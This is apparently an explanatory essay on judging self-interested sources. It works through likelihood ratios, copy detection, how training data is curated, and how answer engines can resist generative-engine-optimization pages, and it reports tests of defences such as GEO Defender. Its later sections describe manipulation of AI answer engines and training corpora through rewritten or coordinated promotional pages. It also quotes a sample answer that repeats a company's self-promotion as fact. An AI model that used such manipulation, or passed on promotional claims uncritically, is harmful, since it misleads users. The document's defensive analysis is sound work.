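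Interested sources often know more about their subject than anyone else. A software company usually knows about faults in its product that no reviewer has found, but it may not disclose them.

### Ask whether it would say the same if the claim were false

The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change someone's mind:

likelihood ratio = P(source says it, if true) ÷ P(source says it, if false)

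If the payroll company would call itself the most accurate with probability 0.95 when that is true and 0.90 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A ratio of 1 means the statement is not evidence either way. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, compare a source whose statements have a ratio of 1 to someone who flips a coin to decide what to report.

To use the ratio, a reader needs a starting probability (the prior) and has to turn it into odds:

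new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The company's listicle covers ten tools. If each is equally likely to be the most accurate, the prior for any one of them is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.06 gives 1.06 to 9, or 10.5%, so the company's praise for itself barely changes the probability.

The prior matters even when the evidence is strong. Hartmann and Sprenger (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, imagine a friend who has just bought a car. About 10% of new cars are Fords. The friend would arrive in a Ford with probability 0.8 after buying one and 0.05 otherwise, so seeing the friend in a Ford has a likelihood ratio of 16. The odds that the friend bought a Ford rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. The chapter gives the answer as 94%, which would be correct only if the prior were 50%. Even specialists can make this mistake, and it always makes an unlikely claim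 look better supported than it is.

Interested sources sometimes provide strong evidence, especially when they admit something against their own interest. Ahrefs, for example, reported that its own conference promotion often backfired. If a company would publish such a result with probability 0.3 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false, publication multiplies the odds that it is true by 30. Small admissions, such as "we're not the cheapest", deserve less credit because they are also used as a sales technique.

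### Count the independent sources

Suppose that ten review pages all name the payroll company's tool as the most accurate, and that each reviewer is twice as likely to pick it if it really is, so each page has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reviewers worked independently, the ratios multiply to 1,024, and the probability that the claim is true rises from the 10% prior to about 99%. If nine of the pages copied the tenth, only one ratio of 2 applies, and the probability rises to about 18%. If all ten copied the company's press release, the probability stays at 10.5%.

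People often fail to distinguish independent support for a claim from mere repetition, as do language models when a prompt repeats a claim. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent primary sources or only one.

Bovens and Hartmann use a murder investigation to explain what independence requires. One witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that counts for little if the witnesses have talked to each other, or if they all saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest. Product reviews can also lack independence even if the reviewers never meet. One reviewer reads the 99.2% figure and writes that the tool is accurate,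 while another reads the same figure and writes that customers must be happy.

Many sources are partly dependent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for k equally reliable sources whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

number of independent sources they are worth = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between pages is 0.5, ten pages count as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of pages could count as more than two. Ten pages with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would then raise the probability from 10% to roughly 28%.

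The formula is exact only for measurements with normally distributed errors, so it is a rough guide for yes-or-no claims. For three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable and with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives the equivalent of 1.88 independent reports, while Shao and colleagues calculate an exact value of 1.70. They also found that telling two recent models to count each source once made the models' answers less accurate when the reports shared a source label but erred independently.

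### Find out who is behind the pages

The quickest way to detect dependence is to find out who owns or pays for the pages. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. One site, which argued against raising the minimum wage, came from a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. The site was presented as the project of a nonpartisan research institute, which came from the same firm.

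All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, in less than three and a half minutes on average. Six of the historians and ten of the students also did so, but took much longer. The fact checkers typically left the page after about half a minute, opened new browser tabs and read what other people had written about the institute, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the others stayed on the site and studied its contents. In another task, seven of the historians commented on the references at the bottom of an advocacy group's article, seeing them as a sign of credibility.

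The researchers picked sites whose backers were already known to journalists, so the study doesn't show how well lateral reading works on a publisher nobody has written about. It also doesn't show how often the method leads people to distrust an honest site.

Searching for the publisher's name may not be enough. One historian who tried to investigate the minimum-wage site typed its name without quotation marks and got a page of results from the site itself. This is more likely with a self-promotional corpus because its publisher has put out so many pages. It helps to put the name in quotation marks, add a word such as "funding" or "lawsuit", and exclude the publisher's own sites from the search.

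### Look for copied wording, shared errors and timing

Copying is common even among reputable publishers. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) matched 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Of the copies it classified, most came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content, and only a few were press releases.

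The researchers' software compares short runs of words. It matched 92% of articles that the researchers had shortened and stripped of credits, but none of the 600 that three language models had rewritten. A second method compares names, dates and numbers, which a rewrite usually keeps. It caught 81–91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the stories that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

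A reader can do a similar check by hand. A reviewer who has used a payroll tool should mention something that isn't in the press release, such as a confusing screen or a call to customer support, although invented details can defeat this check.

Shared errors are the most revealing sign. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree on the right answer, but they will rarely choose the same wrong one by chance. The method turns this into a likelihood ratio for copying. Suppose that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Then:

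- each correct answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2
- each wrong answer they share multiplies the odds by about 400
- each answer on which they differ divides the odds by 5

In an example from the same paper, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copied a third, including its errors about three of the researchers, so a simple vote gets those three wrong. Three shared errors multiply the odds of copying by about 64 million. Excluding the copies makes the vote correct for every researcher except one, on whom the remaining databases all disagree.

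The ratio of 400 is too high for common mistakes, because many people independently misspell a surname in the same way. Dong and colleagues include a version of the method that gives popular errors less weight. Shared errors also can't be identified without knowing the truth, which itself depends on who copied. The software therefore makes a first guess at both, then uses each to improve the other until the results settle.

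The researchers tested this on 877 online bookshops that often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A simple vote among the shops got 71% of the author lists right. Accounting for copying raised this to 83%, and the full method reached 89%.

Pages that appear within hours of each other and change on the same days may share an editor. The accounts in the *GEOHunter* network showed a similar pattern. But independent reviewers also publish around the same time when a product launches, so timing is weak evidence without copied wording or a shared error.

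None of these signs is reliable against a careful deceiver. Shared truths reveal little about copying, so the method works poorly when the copied source is accurate, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources that spread one falsehood among 25 ordinary sources. Even a group of 1,000 that simply copied one another failed, but a group of four succeeded when it was accurate about everything else and supplied a fifth of its entries independently. To spread five falsehoods, the same kind of group needed more than 700 members. A promotional network that publishes mostly sound articles and a single false one would therefore be very hard to detect from the text alone.

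### Look for a test that the source could have failed

A test is useful if its result depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose an accountant with no tie to the payroll company runs the same payroll through all ten tools. The company's tool would come first with probability 0.5 if it is the most accurate and 0.1 if it is not, a ratio of 5. If it comes first, the 18% from the copied reviews rises to about 53%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 and the probability falls to about 11%. One independent test can therefore provide more evidence than nine extra copies of a review. An award that every paying applicant receives doesn't change the probability, because its ratio is 1.

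The result is much weaker evidence if the company can choose which tests to publish. If it commissions five such tests and publishes only a favourable one, it will have a favourable result to publish 97% of the time when the claim is true and 41% when it is false. The ratio drops from 5 to about 2.4, and the 18% rises only to about 34%. Readers therefore have reason to ask who paid for a test and whether anyone announced it before the results came in.

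A source can also be judged by its accuracy on other questions. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google scored websites by how often their facts were correct. Their software extracted 2.8 billion simple statements from the web, such as a person's nationality. The model started each source at 80% accuracy, estimated which statements were true, used those estimates to update each source's accuracy, and repeated the process. It also separated a page's own errors from mistakes the software made in reading it. The team scored about 119 million pages.

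They then examined 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Another 12 had too many trivial facts, like a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. A publisher could therefore earn a high score on easy facts and then make a false claim about its own product. They also left open the problem of detecting copying across billions of pages. A source's good record is most informative when it covers the same kind of claim as the one being weighed, including some claims that were inconvenient for the source.

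### Objections to the procedure

New ideas usually begin with one interested author, so a rule that requires two independent sources would reject nearly all of them. Metales and colleagues tested such a rule in a simulation. When 80% of the true claims had only one source, the rule accepted 22% of all true claims. It also accepted more than 40% of the lies, because some copies were counted as separate sources.

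This is a good argument against requiring a fixed number of sources, but likelihood ratios don't require one. A claim that only its author supports stays near its prior probability, so it is unproven, not false. Self-publishing is often the only way to let others test a claim, and an author who releases the data and says what result would refute the claim gives readers more than an announcement. Readers also need more evidence when the stakes are higher. A manager might try a free handover checklist for a week on a 10% chance that it helps, but nobody should replace a prescribed medicine with a supplement on those odds.

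Independent experts can also share an error. Ten unconnected payroll reviewers may all use the demonstration account the company prepared. AI reviewers have the same problem. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) includes a proof that when all the agents work from the same incomplete information, their answers alone can't show whether a consensus is right.

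Separate owners are therefore not enough, and a reader should also ask what data and methods the sources used. After ten reviews based on the same demonstration account, an eleventh adds very little, and a count of corrections at real client firms would add much more. None of this is a reason to trust the company instead, since it has its own incentive to be wrong.

One objection is that the sources judged "independent" and "credible" tend to be those that are already famous, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Fame is a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 85 trustworthy websites in the Google study, only 20 had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. A vote among the ten online bookshops that others copied most got only 58% of the author lists right.

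The procedure doesn't count fame as evidence, but fame can still affect the result through the prior and through lateral reading, which depends on what other people have written. Readers can partly correct for this by considering how much coverage to expect. The absence of outside comment means almost nothing for a month-old framework, but it is odd if a product has supposedly served thousands of firms for ten years and no customer has mentioned it. Established sources do have one fair advantage, since other people have had more time to test their claims.

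### A one-author framework with a DOI, a dataset and ten web pages

A logistics consultant publishes the "Relay Ladder", a five-step routine for warehouse shift changes. The claim that the routine cuts handover errors by 40% appears in a paper with a DOI, ten web pages and a dataset covering 200 shift changes.

The consultant's word is enough to establish what the five steps are. It is also ordinary evidence that four named warehouses tried the routine, which a phone call could confirm. The claimed 40% reduction in errors needs more support. It combines two claims, that the routine reduces errors at all and that it reduces them by about 40%. A reader might give the first a prior probability of 40% and the second 10%.

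The consultant watched the four warehouses but couldn't see what would have happened without the routine. The dataset shows that all four started after an unusually bad month, so errors would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The DOI has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability of either claim. The data are stronger evidence because anyone can recalculate the result. With a ratio of 2 for both claims, the probability that the routine helps at all rises to 57%, and the probability of a 40% cut rises to 18%.

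Six of the ten pages belong to the consultant. Three more are trade blogs that posted within two days of the announcement and repeat its mistake, giving 208 shift changes when the dataset has 200. These nine pages add no evidence beyond what is in the paper.

The tenth page is by a warehouse manager whom the consultant has never paid. The manager used the routine for six months, found the fourth step impractical and recorded about 10% fewer errors. This is a second source, with its own observations and a complaint that no advertiser would have written. Suppose this report is three times as likely if the routine helps as if it doesn't, but only half as likely if the routine cuts errors by 40% as if it doesn't. The probability that the routine helps at all then rises to 80%, and the probability that it cuts errors by 40% falls back to 10%.

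A warehouse could test the routine by randomly choosing which shifts use it for three months and having someone who doesn't know which shifts were chosen count the errors. Until one does, a reader can credit the consultant with the definition and the four trials, and say that the routine probably helps but the 40% figure is doubtful.

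## Choosing what to keep, label or remove from training data

A curator preparing training data may have billions of documents and can't spend an hour on each, as a reader can with the Relay Ladder, so software has to make most of the decisions. The order of the steps matters because some of them destroy information that others need.

### Group documents by owner and origin

The owner of a document is whoever controls it, and its origin is where the content came from. The consultant's six pages about the Relay Ladder have the same owner. The three trade blogs that repeated the consultant's mistake have different owners but the same origin as those pages.

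Web addresses do not reliably show who owns the content. Zenodo hosts thousands of unrelated authors at one address, and a paid network can spread across many sites. Software can instead match contact details and distinctive sentences, as a reader would by hand.

It's best to group documents before removing copies, because deletion erases the evidence of where they appeared. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical pages while preparing data for Olmo 3, they kept the one that Common Crawl had copied most recently. That favours corrected versions. But if a firm posts an FAQ on twelve hosts, the copy kept could be a mirror that leaves out the firm's name. A curator can avoid losing the connection to the firm by saving all twelve addresses with that copy.

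### Remove copies

Software finds exact copies by calculating a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step removed 67% of the web pages that had passed Olmo 3's first filters. But changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, so a copy with a new footer stays in the data.

A method called MinHash catches most of those. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and estimates how many runs two documents share. Take two definitions:

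- A: "Handover fog is the loss of detail between two shifts"
- B: "Handover fog is the loss of detail between two teams"

Each contains eight three-word runs, and seven appear in both. There are nine different runs in total, so the overlap is 7/9, or 78%.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash instead gives each run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Any of the nine runs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and A and B match if it is one of the seven they share. The chance of a match is therefore also 7/9. Suppose the software repeats this with 112 different numberings, sorts the results into 14 groups of eight, and flags two documents if all eight results in any group match. Then, for an overlap of s:

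chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This near-duplicate check flags about 87% of pairs with an overlap of 78%, but only 5% of pairs with an overlap of 50%. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, near-duplicate removal cut the remaining pages by another 23%. A further step targeted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words) and removed 14% of the remaining text.

These methods miss paraphrases. "Details go missing when one team takes over from another" shares no three-word run with definition A, so they have no chance of detecting it, and a language model can write hundreds of versions like it. Comparing names, dates and numbers, as Metales and colleagues did with news articles, would catch some paraphrases. But deleting every paraphrase would also remove independent explanations, so it seems better to assign paraphrases to their owners and limit each owner's total.

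Copies also build up over time if a developer deduplicates each crawl separately, as FineWeb's developers do. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, of which 58 million would remain if copies were removed across crawls. A promotional page that stays online could accumulate copies in the same way.

Some earlier research, which Ettinger and colleagues cite, treats a high number of duplicates as a weak sign of quality. A publisher can fake that sign by posting the same text on fifty sites. The Olmo 3 team discarded the duplicate counts and later repeated only the pages that scored well for quality in the training data.

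### Limit each owner's share

An origin cap limits how much of the training text on a subject can come from one owner or one original source. Suppose a curator has 1,000 distinct pages about payroll accuracy, 400 of them from one company, and wants no owner to supply more than 10%:

maximum pages from one owner = cap ÷ (1 − cap) × pages from everyone else

With 600 pages from other owners, the company can keep 66.

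The cap should limit each source's share of the text on a subject, because the psychologist's 500 question-and-answer pairs would be a negligible share of any large corpus but might be all it contains on "handover fog". A cap on each website's share of the whole corpus would mostly affect large general sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest 0.2% of sites in DCLM supply 42% of the text.

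The formula gives zero when nobody else has written about a subject, so without a minimum allowance, such as 20 documents per owner, the cap would remove every document about a new idea. Ettinger and colleagues balance their web data across 24 topics and 20 quality levels, but the steps they describe don't group pages by owner. Any size chosen for an owner cap is therefore a guess that each curator would have to test.

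### What quality classifiers measure

Developers of current open corpora usually score pages with a small classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. For DCLM, the good examples were instruction-and-answer pairs and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the main DCLM dataset as the top 10% of pages by this score. The Olmo 3 team used the same two collections for Dolma 3 and added chatbot conversations.

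Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what such a score means for an ideal classifier:

score = P(text among good examples) ÷ [P(text among good examples) + P(text among web pages)]

A page three times as likely to appear among the good examples as among ordinary web pages scores 0.75. The team concludes that the score comes close to measuring similarity in style or subject. It is still useful, because small models trained on high-scoring pages generally did better on school science questions.

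FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. A language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5, a smaller classifier learned to imitate the ratings, and the developers kept pages scoring at least 3. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The rewording raised the classifier's average score from 1.19 to 1.49. With this classifier and two similar ones, it moved roughly 5–7% of pages from rejection to acceptance.

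Fluent promotional prose can score well because it resembles an explanation. A supplement seller's textbook-style account of an invented trial may score higher than a mechanic's accurate but untidy repair notes.

A separate label for commercial influence would help. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias on a five-step scale. They found heavy marketing even in the "high" quality tier of Nemotron-CC, another open corpus. Their largest model takes about 10 hours on one high-end chip to label a million documents, so labelling the 9.7 billion pages left after Olmo 3's deduplication would take roughly 100,000 chip-hours. The team checked the labels against another language model's judgements rather than people's, and hasn't yet tested whether filtering by them produces better models.

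### Whether source labels teach a model to discount

A developer can attach the source to a doubtful document instead of deleting it, and let the model learn from both. Gao and colleagues put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way reached the same average benchmark score after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion.

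When the team replaced each website's name with a random string, the score was the same. The strings still showed which documents came from the same site, and that grouping seems to have been enough to produce the gain, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned which websites to trust.

Labels can affect a model's answers later, though. When Gao and colleagues put the name of a trivia website before common-sense questions, the model scored 7.3 percentage points higher than with the name of an offensive message board. Invented names such as "factquizmaster.com" also helped across a set of tests. A promotional publisher might benefit from a scholarly-sounding web address for the same reason, although Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

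Quality labels have given mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels didn't. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to rounding. Scores rounded to three levels made no difference, while scores in steps of a tenth let a model match a 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens. Using both addresses and detailed scores gave no lasting benefit. These experiments measured general ability, so they don't show whether the model became less likely to state claims from low-scoring pages as fact.

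The best evidence on whether models learn to discount unreliable sources comes from a small artificial test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on definitions of the aliases, each marked with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, while definitions with the other tag contradicted them. They then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the same two tags, but without any pairs to check them against. When answering questions, the model used the new definitions more often if they had the tag that had been reliable earlier.

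The difference was small but statistically significant, and larger in bigger models. However, on one test the model used definitions with a tag it had never seen more than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A model could learn to discount a source in this way only if other documents contradict it. That might work for a seller who makes false claims about well-known medicines. It wouldn't work for "handover fog" if the psychologist wrote everything about it, or for a publisher that is accurate about everything except its own product.

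Even a model that recognises a source may give it too much or too little weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested claims attributed to sources in prompts. When models rated each source before responding, the size of their opinion change correlated more with their own ratings (0.46) than with the source's measured reliability (0.09). Newer models were no better at weighing reliability. Labelling a false document doesn't make it safe to train on, but labels are still worth keeping because a developer can use them to filter the data differently next time.

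### Two ways to get it wrong

If a curator keeps too much, one publisher can define a subject, as 411bz's glossary might for generative engine optimization. State media could do the same for a country's politics in Uyghur, since it supplies about 18% of the Uyghur web pages in one open corpus.

Removing too much is harder to notice than removing too little, because nobody sees the answers a model would otherwise have given. A rule against material without outside citations would remove serious work by independent scholars as well as work by cranks. A filter for commercial text would remove a bakery's opening hours and the only manual for an obscure machine. Idahl and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu's educational filter already favours history and science over business and travel. They also found that commercial bias varies considerably between languages in FineWeb-2, FineWeb's multilingual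 counterpart, so a single threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lax for others.

Even when a detector is accurate, most of the studies it flags can be genuine. Suppose one study in 1,000 is fabricated, and a detector catches 90% of the fabricated ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among a million studies, it flags 900 fabricated ones and 19,980 genuine ones, so about 96% of the flagged studies are genuine. Deleting every flagged study automatically would be a mistake. The curator could have people check the flagged studies that make medical or financial claims, and label the other flagged studies as unverified.

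### Decisions for four items

A curator who keeps a document can still give it less weight. Because the Olmo 3 method repeats high-scoring pages, the simplest way to down-weight promotional text is to include it once at most. These are reasonable starting points:

| Item | Decision | Record with it | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual product manual | Keep one copy of the current version | Manufacturer, product version and date | Evidence that instructions are wrong; claims about rival products need separate treatment |
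| Useful dataset with a promotional card | Keep the checked rows; drop sales copy and instructions to AI systems | Publisher, original sources, licence and how the publisher made the data | A sample of rows that fails to match the stated sources |
| One-author theory archive | Keep distinct works once each, up to the owner's cap | The author behind all pen names, and "proposed by" for coined terms | Use or testing by other people would justify a higher cap |
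| Fabricated study | Drop it, along with its copies and paraphrases | The reason for removal, in a separate log | Evidence that the study took place |

The manual deserves more weight than the theory archive because the manufacturer can know how its product works, but the archive is worth keeping as a record of what its author proposed.

The curator should keep articles that expose a fabricated study. A model trained on Nature's report about bixonimania, but not on the preprints, can learn that the disease is invented. If the curator deletes every mention of the name, the model will have no information about the disease when a user asks.

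### Testing the policy

A curator can start by counting rare coined terms before and after each step. Suppose "handover fog" appears in 600 documents, 570 of them by the psychologist. If the policy keeps 20 of the psychologist's documents and 28 of the other 30, the psychologist's share falls from 95% to 42%. If it keeps only three of the other 30, it has removed most of the independent discussion too.

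Search indexes make this practical at scale. Khan and colleagues used one to examine how often the phrase "journalistic standards" appeared alongside particular news sources in ten open corpora. A curator could likewise check how often a coined term appears alongside its owner's name. Paraphrases that avoid the term would need a separate search.

The next test is to train small models with and without the material. An equal amount of ordinary text has to replace whatever is removed, so that both models train on the same amount of data. Ettinger and colleagues judge new datasets in a similar way. They continue training a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compare it with a model given 10 billion tokens of web text instead. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters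 by training a 1-billion-parameter model on the output of each.

Both teams judged the results by benchmarks, which would barely detect a bias towards one payroll tool. A curator would need to add questions about the promoted products and terms, and about small languages and obscure subjects where the policy might have hurt performance. Testing models of several sizes, before and after instruction tuning, would be better than testing only one. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models, and the source-tag effect became noticeable only at about 1 billion parameters.

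Finally, the curator can check whether answers attribute the claim to its source. A model's answer about handover fog might describe it as a term proposed by one psychologist, present it as an established phenomenon, or be "don't know". If the policy works, more answers should attribute the term, without a large increase in "don't know" answers. Khalifa and colleagues, cited by Gao and colleagues, go further by adding document identifiers to the training data so that a model can name the document behind an answer.

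### What developers document

Some open projects explain their choice of sources in detail. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) list the 30 sources of their eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, name several that they rejected and release their code. They looked out for "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence that they had no right to give. They also manually checked the licences of the 1,000 largest sites in the web portion. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that the developers of this Dutch-first collection chose mostly curated and moderated material to reduce bias and offensive content.

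These checks serve purposes other than judging self-promotion. A company that writes its own glossary and releases it under an open licence would pass the Common Pile's licence test, because it has the right to license that text. The Olmo 3 documentation gives the number of pages removed at each step, but not any owner's share of the pages before and after.

Commercial laboratories have described some of their filters. Nait Saada and colleagues note that Meta used Wikipedia as the standard of quality for its first LLaMA model, and that GPT-3's developers also used a classifier. But outsiders can't tell whether the developers of current commercial models group sources by owner or limit any owner's share. The developers could reveal a good deal without releasing any text by reporting, for a sample of subjects, what share of the documents came from the largest owner.

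## Handling promotional sources when an AI system answers

A curator's decisions only affect future models, while an answer engine has to deal with whatever its search returns today. Suppose someone asks, "What is the best payroll tool for a small firm?", and the engine finds five invented pages:

1. The payroll company, here called Brindlepay, publishes "The ten best payroll tools" and ranks itself first. It reports that 99.2% of its payslips needed no correction last year.
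2. A business blogger repeats the ranking and the figure from Brindlepay's press release.
3. A second blogger does the same in different words.
4. A competitor, Larkbook, lists its price as £6 per employee a month.
5. An accountant with no ties to either company describes running the same 30-person payroll through both tools. Larkbook made no errors and Brindlepay made two.

An engine that counts pages might answer:

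> Brindlepay is the best payroll tool for small firms. Several reviews rank it first, and 99.2% of its payslips need no correction.

Anyone who followed the links would find these statements on the cited pages, so a check of the citations would not catch the problem. A better answer from the same pages would be:

> I found too little independent evidence to name a best tool. In the one independent test I found, an accountant ran a 30-person payroll through Larkbook, which made no errors, and Brindlepay, which made two. Brindlepay ranks itself first and reports that 99.2% of its payslips needed no correction last year, but I found no outside check of that figure. Larkbook charges £6 per employee a month, according to its website.

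### From the search to the wording

The AI system first decides whether to search again. Brindlepay wrote its listicle to match the user's question, so a single search might return the first four pages and miss the accountant's page. A second search, for "payroll software error test", might find that page.

Rewording a question slightly can change which websites an AI system cites. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions and a paraphrase of each to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. The paraphrase changed the set of cited websites for every question on the three Gemini models, for 83% of questions on GPT-5.4 and for 13% on the older GPT-4o. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. At the prices they list, each extra search costs between half a cent and one cent, which is cheap for one answer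 but adds up over millions.

The engine can then group the pages by owner and origin. Pages 1 to 3 all come from Brindlepay, so the engine can pass one of them to the model and note that two bloggers repeated it. This helps because models tend to favour repeated claims. Schuster and colleagues reduced that tendency by retraining a model, but removing the copies first should help with any model.

Next, the engine can flag the publisher's interest. Matching each website's name against the brands the site ranks, as Wells did, would catch Brindlepay's own listicle but not a paid listicle on another site.

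Attributing a claim in the text ("Brindlepay reports that...") adds only a few words and shows who made the claim, which the user may want to know. A link is enough for a claim like a bakery's opening hours. Users will probably stop reading warnings if every sentence carries one.

Without the accountant's page, the engine could report that every ranking it found traces back to Brindlepay, then compare prices and features. It should report that it *found* no independent test, since a few searches can't show that none exists. The same wording would have suited the BBC's hot dog ranking, which had a single source.

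### A defence against rewritten pages

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested GEO Defender, a system designed to make answer engines resist optimized pages automatically. For each question, they took ten web pages and rewrote one using one of seven GEO methods. A ranking model chose five of the ten, and a language model wrote an answer from those five.

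GEO Defender works at both stages. The first part adjusts the ranking model, which gives each page a probability. The adjustment for a page is:

correction = log(new ranking probability ÷ original ranking probability)

Training raises the correction for the original version of a page relative to its rewritten version. It does the same for another relevant page, so the ranker doesn't just memorise particular pairs. A third part of the training objective keeps the corrections for those two ordinary pages similar, which helps preserve their order.

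The second part is a list of rules that goes into the prompt. A language model drafts the rules by comparing answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or that ignored too many good pages. The rules help the answering model decide whether to use a page normally, keep it as a fallback or leave it out. Li and colleagues built the whole system with only 36 examples, and the answering model needs no retraining.

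They tested it on 616 cases with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares how much the answers used ordinary pages with how much they used them for the same questions when nobody had rewritten a page.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
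| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The filter for unusual wording fails because the rewritten pages are fluent. The fixed warning can make a model less likely to use ordinary pages as well as rewritten ones. It had its largest effect on GPT-5.5, where use of the rewritten page fell from 45% to 36% and use of ordinary pages fell from 90% to 72%.

On GPT-5.5, the ranking adjustment alone reduced use of the rewritten page to 10% and kept use of ordinary pages at 99%. The written rules alone also reduced use of the rewritten page to 10%, but use of ordinary pages fell to 78%. With both, use of the rewritten page was 5% and use of ordinary pages was 87%. A developer who worries about losing good evidence might reasonably choose only the ranking adjustment.

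These impressive results measure resistance to optimization, not dishonesty. The "attack" pages keep the facts of the originals, so the system would treat an honest shop that hired a consultant to rewrite its website the same way.

The penalty may also be too large. Half of the ten pages reach the model in any case, so 6% is probably well below the share the page would have had without the rewriting. The measure of ordinary pages doesn't count this loss, because it leaves out the rewritten page. The ranker also has no original version to rank higher when a supplement seller invents a trial in plain prose. GEO Defender would be safer as one signal among several than as a reason to exclude a page.

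### Why account histories help

A paid article about liver pills can look like an unpaid one. *GEOHunter*, which mapped the Chinese promotion network, therefore argues that engines need information about the accounts and platforms behind the articles. The evidence for this is strong because the accounts behave unusually. On Bilibili, *GEOHunter* found that 68% of the network's core accounts began with a promotional article and 96% published one within 90 days of their first post. One title pattern, for a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts. When two accounts on different platforms regularly shared titles, the copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the original.

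Campaigns can also change their text more easily than their accounts. In early September 2026, a bicycle brand's campaign mostly stopped publishing rankings. Of 80 new articles, 71 took other forms, mainly "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then described the brand's "real" standing. A filter for ranking articles would have missed them. But 16 of the 27 accounts that posted them had published rankings for the same brand in August, so checking account histories would have identified those 16.

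*GEOHunter* recommends that answer engines merge near-identical titles and copies before writing an answer, and consider an account's history as well as its host's reputation. It also advises platforms to screen accounts for the signs of coordination that the researchers used to map the network.

The publishing platform is better placed to identify promotional accounts than an outside answer engine, which may see only a few of an account's articles. Baidu runs both a platform and an answer engine, so it could use the same account records for both. Mistakes are likely, and the study barely tested how well its rule excludes ordinary accounts. A match should therefore lower an account's weight, and a person should review the account before the platform removes it.

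### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say

Google has the most explicit policy, since its spam rules now cover AI responses. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that break them. The rules don't clearly forbid a company from publishing a signed list that ranks its own product first.

In October 2026, Google also widened its advice to platforms on preventing spam by their users. The advice now covers tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps, according to *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026). This could help limit promotion on sites that Google wouldn't want to remove altogether. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research at Cornell Tech on how hard it is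 to stop manipulation at the source.

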